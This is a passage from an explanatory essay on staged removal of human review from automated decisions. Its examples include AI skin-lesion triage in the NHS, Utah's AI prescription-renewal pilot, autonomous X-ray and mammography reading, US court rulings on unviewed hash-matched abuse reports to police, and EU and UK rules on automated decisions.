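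Such an alarm works best when it counts each rule and each version of the software separately. A bug that doubles the removals under a small rule may barely change the platform's total. A slow fault may not set off any alarm. LevelUp quotes Discord's promise of better safeguards "so this can't quietly happen again", but Discord's wrongful bans averaged fewer than six an hour until the end of June. On a platform that bans thousands of accounts a day, no sensible limit on the total would have caught them. An audit of one ban in a thousand probably would have caught them within a few weeks.

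## Removing the check in stages in medical triage

Some health services remove prior review in stages, and start each stage only if the evidence from the previous one supports it. Doctors first check every decision before it takes effect, then check decisions after they take effect, and finally check only a random sample. YouTube had no time for a staged removal in March 2020, when it sent many of its reviewers home.

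### Skin lesions that no dermatologist sees

UK dermatologists receive about 1.2 million referrals a year. Around 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. The National Health Service (NHS) aims to give each urgent patient an answer within 28 days. In 2023/24 it missed that target for 120,000 of more than 650,000 people, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

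Skin Analytics' DERM software takes some of these patients out of the queue. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, explains the procedure in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM labels it as one of three skin cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or basal cell carcinoma), as a pre-cancer or unusual mole, or as benign. If the lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns the most serious label.

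A dermatologist reviews every lesion that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. A patient whose lesion is labelled benign leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. In effect, the review band extends to the top of the scale and DERM acts alone only when it clears a patient, so the main risk is a false negative. A hospital can guard against this with a *second read*, in which a dermatologist also checks the lesions DERM labelled benign.

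*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that a test catches, and *specificity* is the share of other lesions that it correctly clears. NICE's *Committee discussion* gives both for two studies that compared DERM alone with dermatologists:

| Study | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 (dermatologists saw patients in person) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
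| DERM-005 (dermatologists saw photographs) | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |

Neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent to the dermatologists, and the estimates are imprecise. In DERM-005, DERM's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 98%. The company has much more data from NHS services that used DERM between April 2020 and November 2023, where DERM alone caught 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. Given results like these, some sites let DERM discharge patients without a second read, and staff told NICE they were discharging more people and doing fewer biopsies.

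The signatures on Cigna's refusals were a formality, but second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. Most of the patients whose discharges they overturned probably did not have cancer, though, because DERM was catching at least 96% of the cancers at those trusts.

NICE's outside assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Suppose DERM assesses 1,000 lesions, of which 60 are cancers, and clears 42% of the others, the rate used in the company's economic model. It discharges about 398 patients, three of whom have cancer. If dermatologists overturn 45% of the discharges, they recall about 179 people and find, on average, 1.8 of the three cancers. At the company's price of £17 per second read, each extra cancer costs about £3,800 to find, plus the cost of seeing the other patients they recall.

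That seems reasonable for finding a melanoma early, but dermatologists are in shorter supply than money. A 2021 report listed 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England and 159 vacancies. Each unnecessary urgent appointment delays another patient, such as someone with painful psoriasis. NICE's assessors thought that using DERM without a second read could roughly halve the number of eligible lesions referred to a dermatologist.

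### NICE's conditions and the clinicians' objections

NICE's 2024 draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, called for more research before the NHS used DERM. A panel then ruled that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early decisions. The final guidance, published in May 2025, allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company and hospitals collect evidence. A professional must still review lesions on black or brown skin, and hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy. NICE can withdraw the guidance if it doesn't receive this evidence. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

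NHS England suggests that a new site start with a second read and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence". It doesn't specify how many cases or what error rate would justify that confidence, so a busy hospital could drop the second read after a few good months.

Clinicians raised objections that better sensitivity wouldn't resolve. DERM recognises only a limited set of benign lesions and pre-cancers, whereas a dermatologist may diagnose whatever the patient has. If someone has an inflammatory skin disease, DERM may correctly rule out cancer and send them to the back of a slower queue without a diagnosis. This would shorten the urgent queue but lengthen the routine one. Dermatologists who see a patient in person can also examine the whole body and find other lesions, though they told NICE they rarely have time to do this now.

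The committee's lay members preferred a face-to-face assessment. They worried that people cleared by software alone might not believe the result and would go back to their GP, which would use up some of the time saved.

### How many clean cases are enough

A hospital that wants to drop the second read needs to know how often DERM misses a cancer. Finding no misses suggests that the rate is low, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases checked.

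If DERM misses a share p of cancers, the chance that it misses none of n confirmed cancers is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the cases are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Confirmed cases with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible |
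|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 confirmed cancers without a miss. Since 6% of urgent referrals are cancers, that means about 50,000 referrals. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 4,700 confirmed cancers.

The calculation is stricter when done separately for each type of cancer. Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, studied DERM at two NHS trusts using 1,150 confirmed malignancies, including 249 melanomas. Even if DERM had caught all 249, its true miss rate for melanoma could still have been 1.2%.

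Patients may care more about the chance that a lesion DERM has cleared is cancer. In the example of 1,000 lesions, that chance is 3 in 398, or about 1 in 130. DERM would have to catch more than 99% of cancers to get it below 1 in 1,000. Dermatologists don't get it below 1 in 1,000 either. With the sensitivity and specificity they had in DERM-005, about 1 in 380 of the lesions they cleared would be cancer.

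It is fairer to require DERM to do about as well as dermatologists, but showing that it does also takes many cases. If both really catch 95% of cancers, a trial needs nearly 1,500 cancers in each group for an 80% chance of showing that DERM is no more than two percentage points worse.

### Why confirmation is slow and may not transfer

A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer within weeks, but doctors rarely take one from a lesion that DERM has cleared. If DERM was wrong, the hospital may find out only when the patient comes back months later, and some patients may go to a different hospital instead. Suppose a hospital discharges 300 people a month and waits a year for any missed cancers to appear. The hospital would need ten months to discharge 3,000 people and 22 months to learn what happened to all of them.

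The second read catches many of these misses within days, so it provides evidence about DERM's errors much sooner. A hospital should do most of its counting of misses before it drops the second read, because afterwards each miss is harder to find and more harmful.

Thomas and colleagues found no case in which DERM discharged a lesion that later came back as a cancer. This is encouraging, but patients discharged near the end of the study had little time to return. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out in a commentary on the study that the company had modified DERM partway through. Results from one version don't automatically apply to the next, so some of the evidence has to be collected again for the modified version.

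Many cases also never get a confirmed outcome. Of the 85,955 lesions in the company's NHS data, NICE could use only 27,747 to calculate sensitivity. If patients who drop out of the records are more likely to have a missed cancer, the published figure is too high. The original researchers' *Response* to the commentary accepted that such a bias was possible but said that it did not substantially undermine their results. It added that a later quarterly report, based on about 30,000 lesions with a final diagnosis at 11 NHS deployments, still showed DERM above its targets.

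Good overall results may not show how well a tool works for a small group. Stakeholders told NICE that Black and Asian patients account for fewer than 1 in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses. At that rate, 3,000 confirmed cancers would include fewer than 15 from these groups. Even if DERM caught all 15, its true miss rate for these patients could still be 18%. The company's data show no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but with so few cases, NICE was right to keep the second read for these patients.

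Results can also change with the equipment, because a new phone or lens may produce images whose colours and sharpness differ from those DERM was trained on. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a related problem with Google's breast-screening AI. The system did well on 115,973 old mammograms from five NHS screening services. But when 12 sites ran it on new cases, without letting it affect patients, the scores had shifted and the threshold needed recalibrating. A site that had copied the old threshold and removed its readers would have been relying on the wrong cut-off. A silent trial like this is a sensible first stage for any such system.

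### Utah's stages for renewing prescriptions

Utah has set numbers for its stages. In January 2026 it began letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient chooses a medicine, answers a few questions and pays $4. The AI can only repeat a prescription that a clinician has already written, and it can't change the dose or renew controlled substances.

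The Utah Department of Commerce set out similar stages for another company, Legion Health, and added minimum rates of agreement between the AI and the physicians:

| Stage | When a physician reviews | Doctronic's cases | Agreement Legion needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | First 250 in each medication group | Above 98% |
| 2 | After the renewal | Next 1,000 | Above 99% |
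| 3 | Afterwards, for a random sample | All later cases | No fixed rate given |

Doctronic could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later changed this to 250 in each medication group and must also approve the move. This is an improvement because 250 safe renewals of blood pressure tablets are poor evidence that antidepressant renewals will be safe.

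The test samples are still small. By the 3/n rule, 250 cases without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as 1.2%. Legion could pass its first test with four disagreements in 250, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6%. A test of this size is enough to reject a bad system but not to show that serious errors are rare.

Accounts of Doctronic's second stage also differ. Healthesystems reports that physicians will review every decision on the 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. This matters because, if reviewers find no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3% after 100 reviews, but only 0.3% after 1,000.

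In Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The agreement rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as correct when either of two physicians accepts it. But the second physician apparently saw only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it.

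The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician. In 31% of the cases it escalated on clinical grounds, physicians thought it had been too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. Lowering the threshold this way would help patients, but the existing agreement rates don't cover the extra renewals it would let through.

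Agreement is a limited measure because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the physician might agree with it and both would be wrong. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine who found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some of the medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to health records, and compared the advantages of access with the information prescribers routinely have. The comparison is fair, since many doctors presumably renew prescriptions with an incomplete record too.

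By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, the rate of such disagreements was above 2%, too high for the test that Legion has to pass. At most two medication groups could have reached 250 completed renewals by then. The pilot was still in its first stage in August, so these disagreements are also examples of prior review working as intended.

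In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the program. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). That was a good reason in April, but it will no longer apply once the second stage begins. The board's chair, Alan Smith, is also concerned about what patients lose when they skip a visit, and told the Associated Press that their circumstances have often changed when they return after six months.

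### Reporting normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are another candidate because most of them are normal. Published estimates of the share with an abnormality range from 1% to 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. An AI could issue the reports on X-rays it classifies as normal and leave the rest to radiologists.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the UK could let AI report normal films by itself. Some systems catch more than 99% of abnormal films when their thresholds are set for autonomous use, but they clear only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. If 100 of 1,000 films were abnormal, the AI would report between about 250 and 600 films by itself, and at 99% sensitivity one of those reports would be wrong.

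Radiologists make such mistakes too. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a search for missed findings in 25,104 films that radiologists had already reported. Software flagged possible discrepancies, and radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, or about 1.4 per 1,000 films. The true number is probably higher, because the software must have overlooked some. An AI that missed one abnormal film in 1,000 would therefore not obviously be worse than current practice.

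The company Oxipit already has European certification for software that reports normal X-rays autonomously. UK radiation rules still require a person to sign off each report. They also define a report as a clinical evaluation, which involves more than the image. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal, and an AI that sees only the X-ray would lack the information needed to suggest one.

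Removing radiologists would remove the usual way of finding errors, which is to compare one reading with another. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the films the AI classified as normal. If the AI clears 1,000 films a week and radiologists reread 5% of them, they will check 3,000 in 60 weeks. This would also help them stay familiar with normal films. Radiologists who saw only abnormal films might lose their sense of what normal looks like, and would then be weaker reviewers if the hospital needed to bring the check back.

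### Sorting mammograms that people still read

A large Swedish trial called MASAI used AI to reduce radiologists' reading work without removing the human reader. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also see the software's findings.

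Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in The Lancet in January 2026, based on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

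The trial provides stronger evidence than there is for DERM or Doctronic, but it supports a different policy. A radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group, so the trial can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring ones.

Norwegian data give some idea of the risk. The software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. If radiologists had read only the top-scoring examinations, they would have missed about 13% of those cancers with the older version and 6.5% with the newer one. A clinic that left only the very lowest-scoring examinations unread would miss fewer, but it would need its own trial to know how many.

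### What doctors can find out later

A tumour exists whether or not the software detects it, so a biopsy, a later scan or a cancer diagnosis at another hospital can eventually show that a discharge was wrong. A trial can also count the cancers that appear in each group. These checks are slow and miss some cases, but they don't depend on a second person's opinion of the same image.

In most moderation, no similar later event proves whether the software was right, for example when it removes a joke as harassment. The best available answer usually comes from someone else reading the post more carefully, and careful readers disagree. Spam and fraud sometimes leave better evidence, such as a victim's bank statement, but not if the platform bans the suspect first.

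A platform could still remove its reviewers in stages. At forty cases an hour, moderators could judge 3,000 proposed bans in 75 hours of work, while a hospital may wait years for 3,000 confirmed cancers. If the moderators agreed with all 3,000 bans, the platform could conclude that its software and moderators rarely disagree about bans, but both could be making the same mistakes.

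## Reports to police that no person has read

A match can cause a user to lose their account. In the United States it can also lead to a report to the police, which software may send before anyone has opened the file.

In October 2020, Google's software flagged about 220 files in the Google Drive account of Stephen Johnson, whom a jury later convicted of possessing and transporting child sexual abuse material. According to Judge Pan (2026) in *United States v. Johnson*, the software sent 19 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose computers did a preliminary investigation and forwarded the results to a police task force. In December, a Washington detective, Thomas Sullivan, opened three or four of the videos. He was the first person to look at any of them since the software flagged them.

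### From the scan to the detective

US law doesn't require platforms to search for child sexual abuse material, but they must report any "apparent" case they know of. The reports, called CyberTips, go to the CyberTipline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). A CyberTip usually includes the file, account details and a note on whether a platform employee opened the file. NCMEC uses the IP address to work out where the user lives, then passes the tip to police there.

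Reports to police can go wrong even when people have looked at some of the files. Judge Thacker (2026), in *United States v. Lowers*, describes a user who uploaded 156 files to Google Drive in September 2019. All of them matched Google's database of known material, and a Google reviewer opened 31. NCMEC placed the user in Bedford County, Virginia, where the sheriff's office left the report unread for half a year. An investigator there traced the address to Chesapeake, another part of the state. In October 2020 police searched a family's home in Chesapeake, seized ten devices and found nothing on them. The parents' 21-year-old son, Nico Lowers, had moved to North Carolina, where he eventually confessed.

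The missing review caused a legal problem, though not those delays. Without a warrant, the Chesapeake detective opened at least three of the 125 files that nobody had viewed, and the appeals court held that this was an unlawful search. She could probably have avoided this by choosing from the 31 files that Google's reviewer had already opened.

When a platform reports a match without opening the file, the police receive a fingerprint and a category, such as a code for a sexual act involving an adolescent. They know that someone once judged a matching file to be illegal, but usually not how carefully that person looked or whether the user's copy is identical. They may need a warrant to open the file, and they have to sort the serious tips from the useless ones before they know what the files contain.

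Suppose a task force receives 600 unopened tips a month and each warrant takes an officer two hours. That comes to 1,200 hours, or the full working time of more than eight officers. A platform employee who spent 30 seconds viewing one file from each tip would need five hours. One opened file is often enough, because an officer can look at it and describe it in a warrant application for the rest.

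Google sent 547,875 CyberTips in 2020. Opening one file in each would have taken about 4,600 hours, roughly a year's work for three people. Sparing those people from pictures of abuse that a colleague had already seen is a real reason to leave the files closed, but an officer has to look at the pictures later anyway.

### What a private search allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search someone's private property. It restricts the government, not companies acting on their own. Under the *private search doctrine*, if a company searches a customer's property and finds something suspicious, officers may repeat the search without a warrant, provided they don't go beyond it.

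Two Supreme Court cases show the limits of the private search doctrine. In *Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called the authorities. An agent could lawfully reopen the parcel because it was virtually certain to contain nothing else of significance. In *Walter* (1980), boxes of films were delivered to the wrong address. The recipients read the labels, which described obscene films, and held one film up to the light but could not see what was on it. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector, which was unlawful because watching a film reveals more than reading its label.

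Courts now disagree about whether a hash match counts as looking at the file or is more like reading its label. If it counts as looking, an officer who opens the file only repeats the company's search. Otherwise, the officer is the first to search it.

| Court | Case | Can a match replace a person's viewing? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | Yes |
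| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | No |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | No |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | *Gasper* (January 2026) | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | Yes |
| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson* (July 2026) | Left open |

The circuits are regional federal appeals courts, so police may need a warrant to open the files in a Google report in Virginia but not in Florida. The Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC as part of the government in a 2016 case, so its staff also can't simply open files that the platforms didn't open. In the *Lowers* case, NCMEC's employee opened only the 31 files that Google's reviewer had seen.

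### Does a match repeat a human judgement?

Richard Brillhart's Google accounts contained four illegal files. Google's staff had viewed three, and its software had matched the fourth. In *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Newsom (2026) reasons that a person had in effect judged the fourth file too, because a Google employee had once viewed the same image in someone else's account and classified it as illegal, and Google had stored its hash. The later match only saved an employee from repeating that judgement.

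The argument depends on the match being reliable. Newsom cites a guide for judges that puts the chance of two different files having the same hash below one in a billion. A computer comparing hashes is also less likely than a person to confuse two similar pictures. Newsom rejects the comparison between a hash and the label on a film box, because a label is someone's description of the film and may be wrong, while software calculates the hash from the same data that produces the picture.

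Thacker's main reply is that nobody had opened Lowers's own file. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so Lowers could not have complained if the police had searched a stranger's account. Thacker concludes that, likewise, Google's look at a stranger's file can't remove Lowers's privacy in his own. On this view, a match is like knowing that a sealed envelope contains a copy of a letter you have read. You may be sure what the letter says, but the police still need a warrant to open the envelope.

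Newsom answers that the match connects the earlier judgement to the suspect by showing that the same file is now in the suspect's account. The two judges also disagree about how much an officer learns by looking at the pictures. Thacker points out that a hash is a meaningless string of characters to a reader, whereas the detective could describe the pictures. Newsom accepts that an officer may see more detail, but thinks the important question is whether the company had examined that file at all.

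For exact copies, Newsom's argument about accuracy is the stronger one, but accuracy depends on both the software finding the right file and the person who first classified it being right. If reviewers wrongly classify 1 in 200 of the images they add, and innocent images circulate as widely as illegal ones, about 1 in 200 matches will point to an innocent image even if the software matches perfectly. One mistake can also lead to reports against everyone who has a copy, just as one mistake led to removals of the Colombian police cartoon. Thacker cites a 2024 case in which Facebook reported a match that didn't meet the legal definition of child pornography, and an FBI agent opened both images without a warrant.

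The two courts also had different evidence. In *Brillhart*, an investigator testified that files with the same hash are the same file, and nobody contradicted her. In *Lowers*, the government offered no evidence of how reliable Google's method was, and a Google employee even stated that the company looked for "exact or very similar" images. Better evidence about the software would not have changed the result, though, because Thacker's ruling also had other grounds.

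### Near matches and new pictures

The tool in Johnson's case can flag a video if any part of it matches part of a known one. It also finds slightly altered versions and clips mixed with other material. If a ten-minute home video contains a five-second match, an officer who plays the whole video sees nearly ten minutes that no one at Google has examined.

Pan knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match, and the D.C. Circuit declined to do so. It assumed that Sullivan had needed a warrant. After Sullivan had looked at the first few videos, a prosecutor told him to apply for a warrant to view them all, but a magistrate judge refused to sign it, saying that he didn't need one. The appeals court upheld Johnson's conviction because Sullivan was entitled to rely on this advice, even if it was wrong.

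Wisconsin's *Gasper* case may have gone further than Pan's survey suggests. Snapchat flagged a 16-second video using PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool designed to recognise altered copies as well as identical ones. According to the State Bar of Wisconsin, the first person to view the video worked for the state's justice department. Police1's *Is nongovernmental AI searching a private search?* explains that the state's supreme court still found "virtual certainty" about the video's contents and rejected the argument that a human must have carried out the original search. Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists it for the justices' conference of September 28.

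A classifier that looks for new abuse material is a harder case than the match in *Brillhart*, which repeated a person's decision. The classifier's score is a prediction about a picture that no one has judged. Newsom says in a footnote that the court did not need to decide whether a private search requires human involvement. According to the opinion, when a suspicious file has no match, a Google employee examines it before Google reports it.

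The error rates are different too. Suppose people upload 10 million new pictures a day, of which 1 in 100,000 shows abuse, and a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others. Each day it would flag 90 pictures of abuse and about 1,000 innocent ones. If the platform reported them all without checking them, more than nine in ten of the pictures that officers opened would be innocent, and some would be parents' photographs of their own children in the bath. A flag would fall very far short of virtual certainty that a picture shows abuse. A much higher threshold would reduce the false flags, but the classifier would then miss more children who are being abused now, and finding them is the main reason to look for new material.

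Some judges would treat the human check as irrelevant. In a separate opinion in *Johnson*, Judge Randolph compares Google's software to a police dog trained to smell drugs. He also argues that Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy because Google had warned users that it looked for such files. Thacker rejects this second argument, because hotel guests know that a cleaner will come into the room but don't expect the police to search it.

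In their October *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) asked the US Supreme Court to settle this question. The Seventh Circuit had held that their client, Adam Blocker, gave up his Fourth Amendment rights in stored files by accepting a company's terms of service. They rely on *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held in June that police carried out a search when they obtained a phone user's location data from Google. Randolph thinks *Chatrie* is different because a phone produces location data automatically, while a person chooses to store illegal pictures. This argument works less well for someone whose innocent picture the software has wrongly flagged.

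### How much a warrant protects

Even where police need a warrant to open a file, a match may be enough to get one. A judge only has to find a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, a much lower standard than virtual certainty. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in *Wilson* that a match doesn't substitute for a person viewing the file, but in May 2026 it decided that matches could support a warrant to search a suspect's property even though officers had viewed none of the files. The court wrote that requiring them to look first would in effect demand certainty (opinion reprinted in Devin's Digest, 2026).

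The standard may be harder to meet when police want to search a home based on a single tip. In *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026), a Seventh Circuit opinion reproduced and summarized by Law.co, the government conceded that a CyberTip alone doesn't justify searching the location linked to its internet address. No one at Microsoft, Google or NCMEC had opened the files, and a Wisconsin agent viewed them without a warrant. The government didn't dispute on appeal that the agent's viewing was unlawful, although Wisconsin's supreme court had allowed much the same thing in *Gasper*. The Seventh Circuit upheld the search warrant because the agent had other evidence, including a suggestive file name and a 2015 report that Braun's son had seen him chatting online with very young girls.

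The courts allowed prosecutors to use the disputed evidence in all five of these federal appeals from 2026: *Lowers*, *Johnsen* (the Ninth Circuit's May case), *Brillhart*, *Johnson* and *Braun*. Unlawful viewing therefore doesn't usually let a guilty person go free. The warrant is more useful to people whom the software has wrongly flagged, because a judge can ask what supports the report before an officer opens their files. This check is limited because the judge normally sees a written description of the match, not the picture, and so can't tell whether the original classification was wrong.

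All five cases concern people whom police caught with illegal material or charged with producing it. Someone wrongly reported over a harmless picture would rarely appear in such a case, because there would be nothing to prosecute. Court decisions are therefore a poor guide to how often unread reports are wrong.

### Tips that police stopped accepting

Better evidence on the quality of reports came from the trial of New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta, where Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, testified in February 2026. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports that McNulty had written to Meta in 2023 to say that its tips lacked credibility with the police. At that time, about two thirds of the country's specialist child-exploitation units were refusing Meta's tips because of their poor quality.

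McNulty described two common faults in Meta's reports. Meta kept reporting the same viral pictures and memes, which people may share as a joke or out of outrage. It also reported accounts that hackers had taken over but gave only the original owner's details, so investigators followed the wrong person.

Adding reviewers who see only the pictures would help identify memes, which a person can often recognise, but not hacked accounts. A picture of real abuse looks the same whether the account's owner or a hacker uploaded it, so recognising a hacked account requires login records.

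The volume made both faults worse. NCMEC counted 36.2 million reports to its CyberTipline in 2023, about 29 million of them from Facebook and Instagram. Viewing one file from each of those 29 million reports for 30 seconds would take around 240,000 hours, or nearly 160 people working for a year. The work would be distressing, but a company of Meta's size could afford a team that large. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun to let platforms combine related reports. McNulty described a "severe decline" that year in both the quality and quantity of reports.

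Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had described similar problems in April 2024, after interviewing 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and elsewhere. Officers often could not tell which of two similar tips would lead them to a child in danger. Platforms left out useful details or failed to mark likely memes. The researchers also found that unopened files slowed investigations, because NCMEC's staff and the police could not freely open them.

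Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, responded in March by blaming federal law for the excess reports. Hughes and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*, add that New Mexico officials had called many of the tips "trash". Sinha has a point, because the law penalises a platform that knowingly fails to report, while a useless tip does the platform almost no harm. Suppose Meta loses 100 from a missed report and 1 from a useless one. By the earlier formula, Meta is better off reporting whenever the probability of a real case is above about 1%. If we also count the wasted police time, which Meta doesn't bear, and this raises the loss from a useless tip to 25, the threshold should be 20%.

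This defence explains the number of reports better than their quality. A viral video of real abuse is still illegal, so Meta has to report it even if the person who shared it was horrified. But McNulty explained that a platform can choose what information it provides in a report, which would allow Meta to mark a file as a likely meme or mention that the account's password had just changed.

In March, the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. *Мета треба да плати 375 милиони долари*, from the Macedonian news site Meta.mk, says that investigators had blamed the useless reports on too much reliance on AI moderation. The verdict doesn't settle that claim, because the jury was deciding whether Meta had broken consumer protection law, and Meta said it would appeal. McNulty herself said that the reports had improved over the previous two years or so. However, *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs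 Work, NM Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) says that in May an executive of a child protection organisation told the judge there were still "ongoing quality issues". The executive also said that encrypted messages had made it harder to provide reports that police could act on, a problem that more reviewers wouldn't solve.

### An account that people reviewed and did not report

Human review can also stop a report that should have gone to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and investigators identified a ChatGPT account whose owner was using it in connection with violence. OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. It decided against this because its threshold for a referral was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it saw no such risk. In February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in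 Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI disclosed its decision after the shooting. It later told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would refer the same account to the police under the new ones. Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented an attack eight months later. But a threshold that requires imminent danger will exclude most people who are months away from acting, however carefully a reviewer reads their messages.

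Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with disturbing violent messages, and five of the owners will later attack someone. If the company reports all 10,000, police receive 2,000 reports for each future attacker, and most of the other reports are about people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell. A police visit could harm some of them, and others might stop telling anyone what they were thinking.

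An abuse picture is evidence of a past crime, whereas these messages are only weak evidence of what someone might do. OpenAI's staff could read the conversations, but they had no access to police records or to anyone who knew the user. For borderline cases, a company could consult a small team of threat assessors who can check such records before deciding whether officers should visit. The company would still have to share some private conversations of people who were never going to hurt anyone.

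## Rules on decisions made without a person

Search law restricts what the police may do with a report that no person has read. Other laws restrict the organisation whose software takes the action, and differ mainly in when they require a person to be involved.

| Rule | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | A person decides, unless an exception applies | Under the exceptions, a person on request |
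| California's SB 1120, on health insurance | A clinician decides every refusal on medical grounds | No new right |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not yet in application) | Someone must be able to step in, but need not check each case | The same person must be able to reverse the result |
| UK data protection law since February 2026 | Usually nobody | A person on request |
| EU Digital Services Act | Nobody | Notice that the platform used software, and a person involved in complaints |

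### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

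The main ruling on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

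The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders relied so heavily on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker, and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

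The court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. This protects people who never appeal, at least if a regulator checks for violations.

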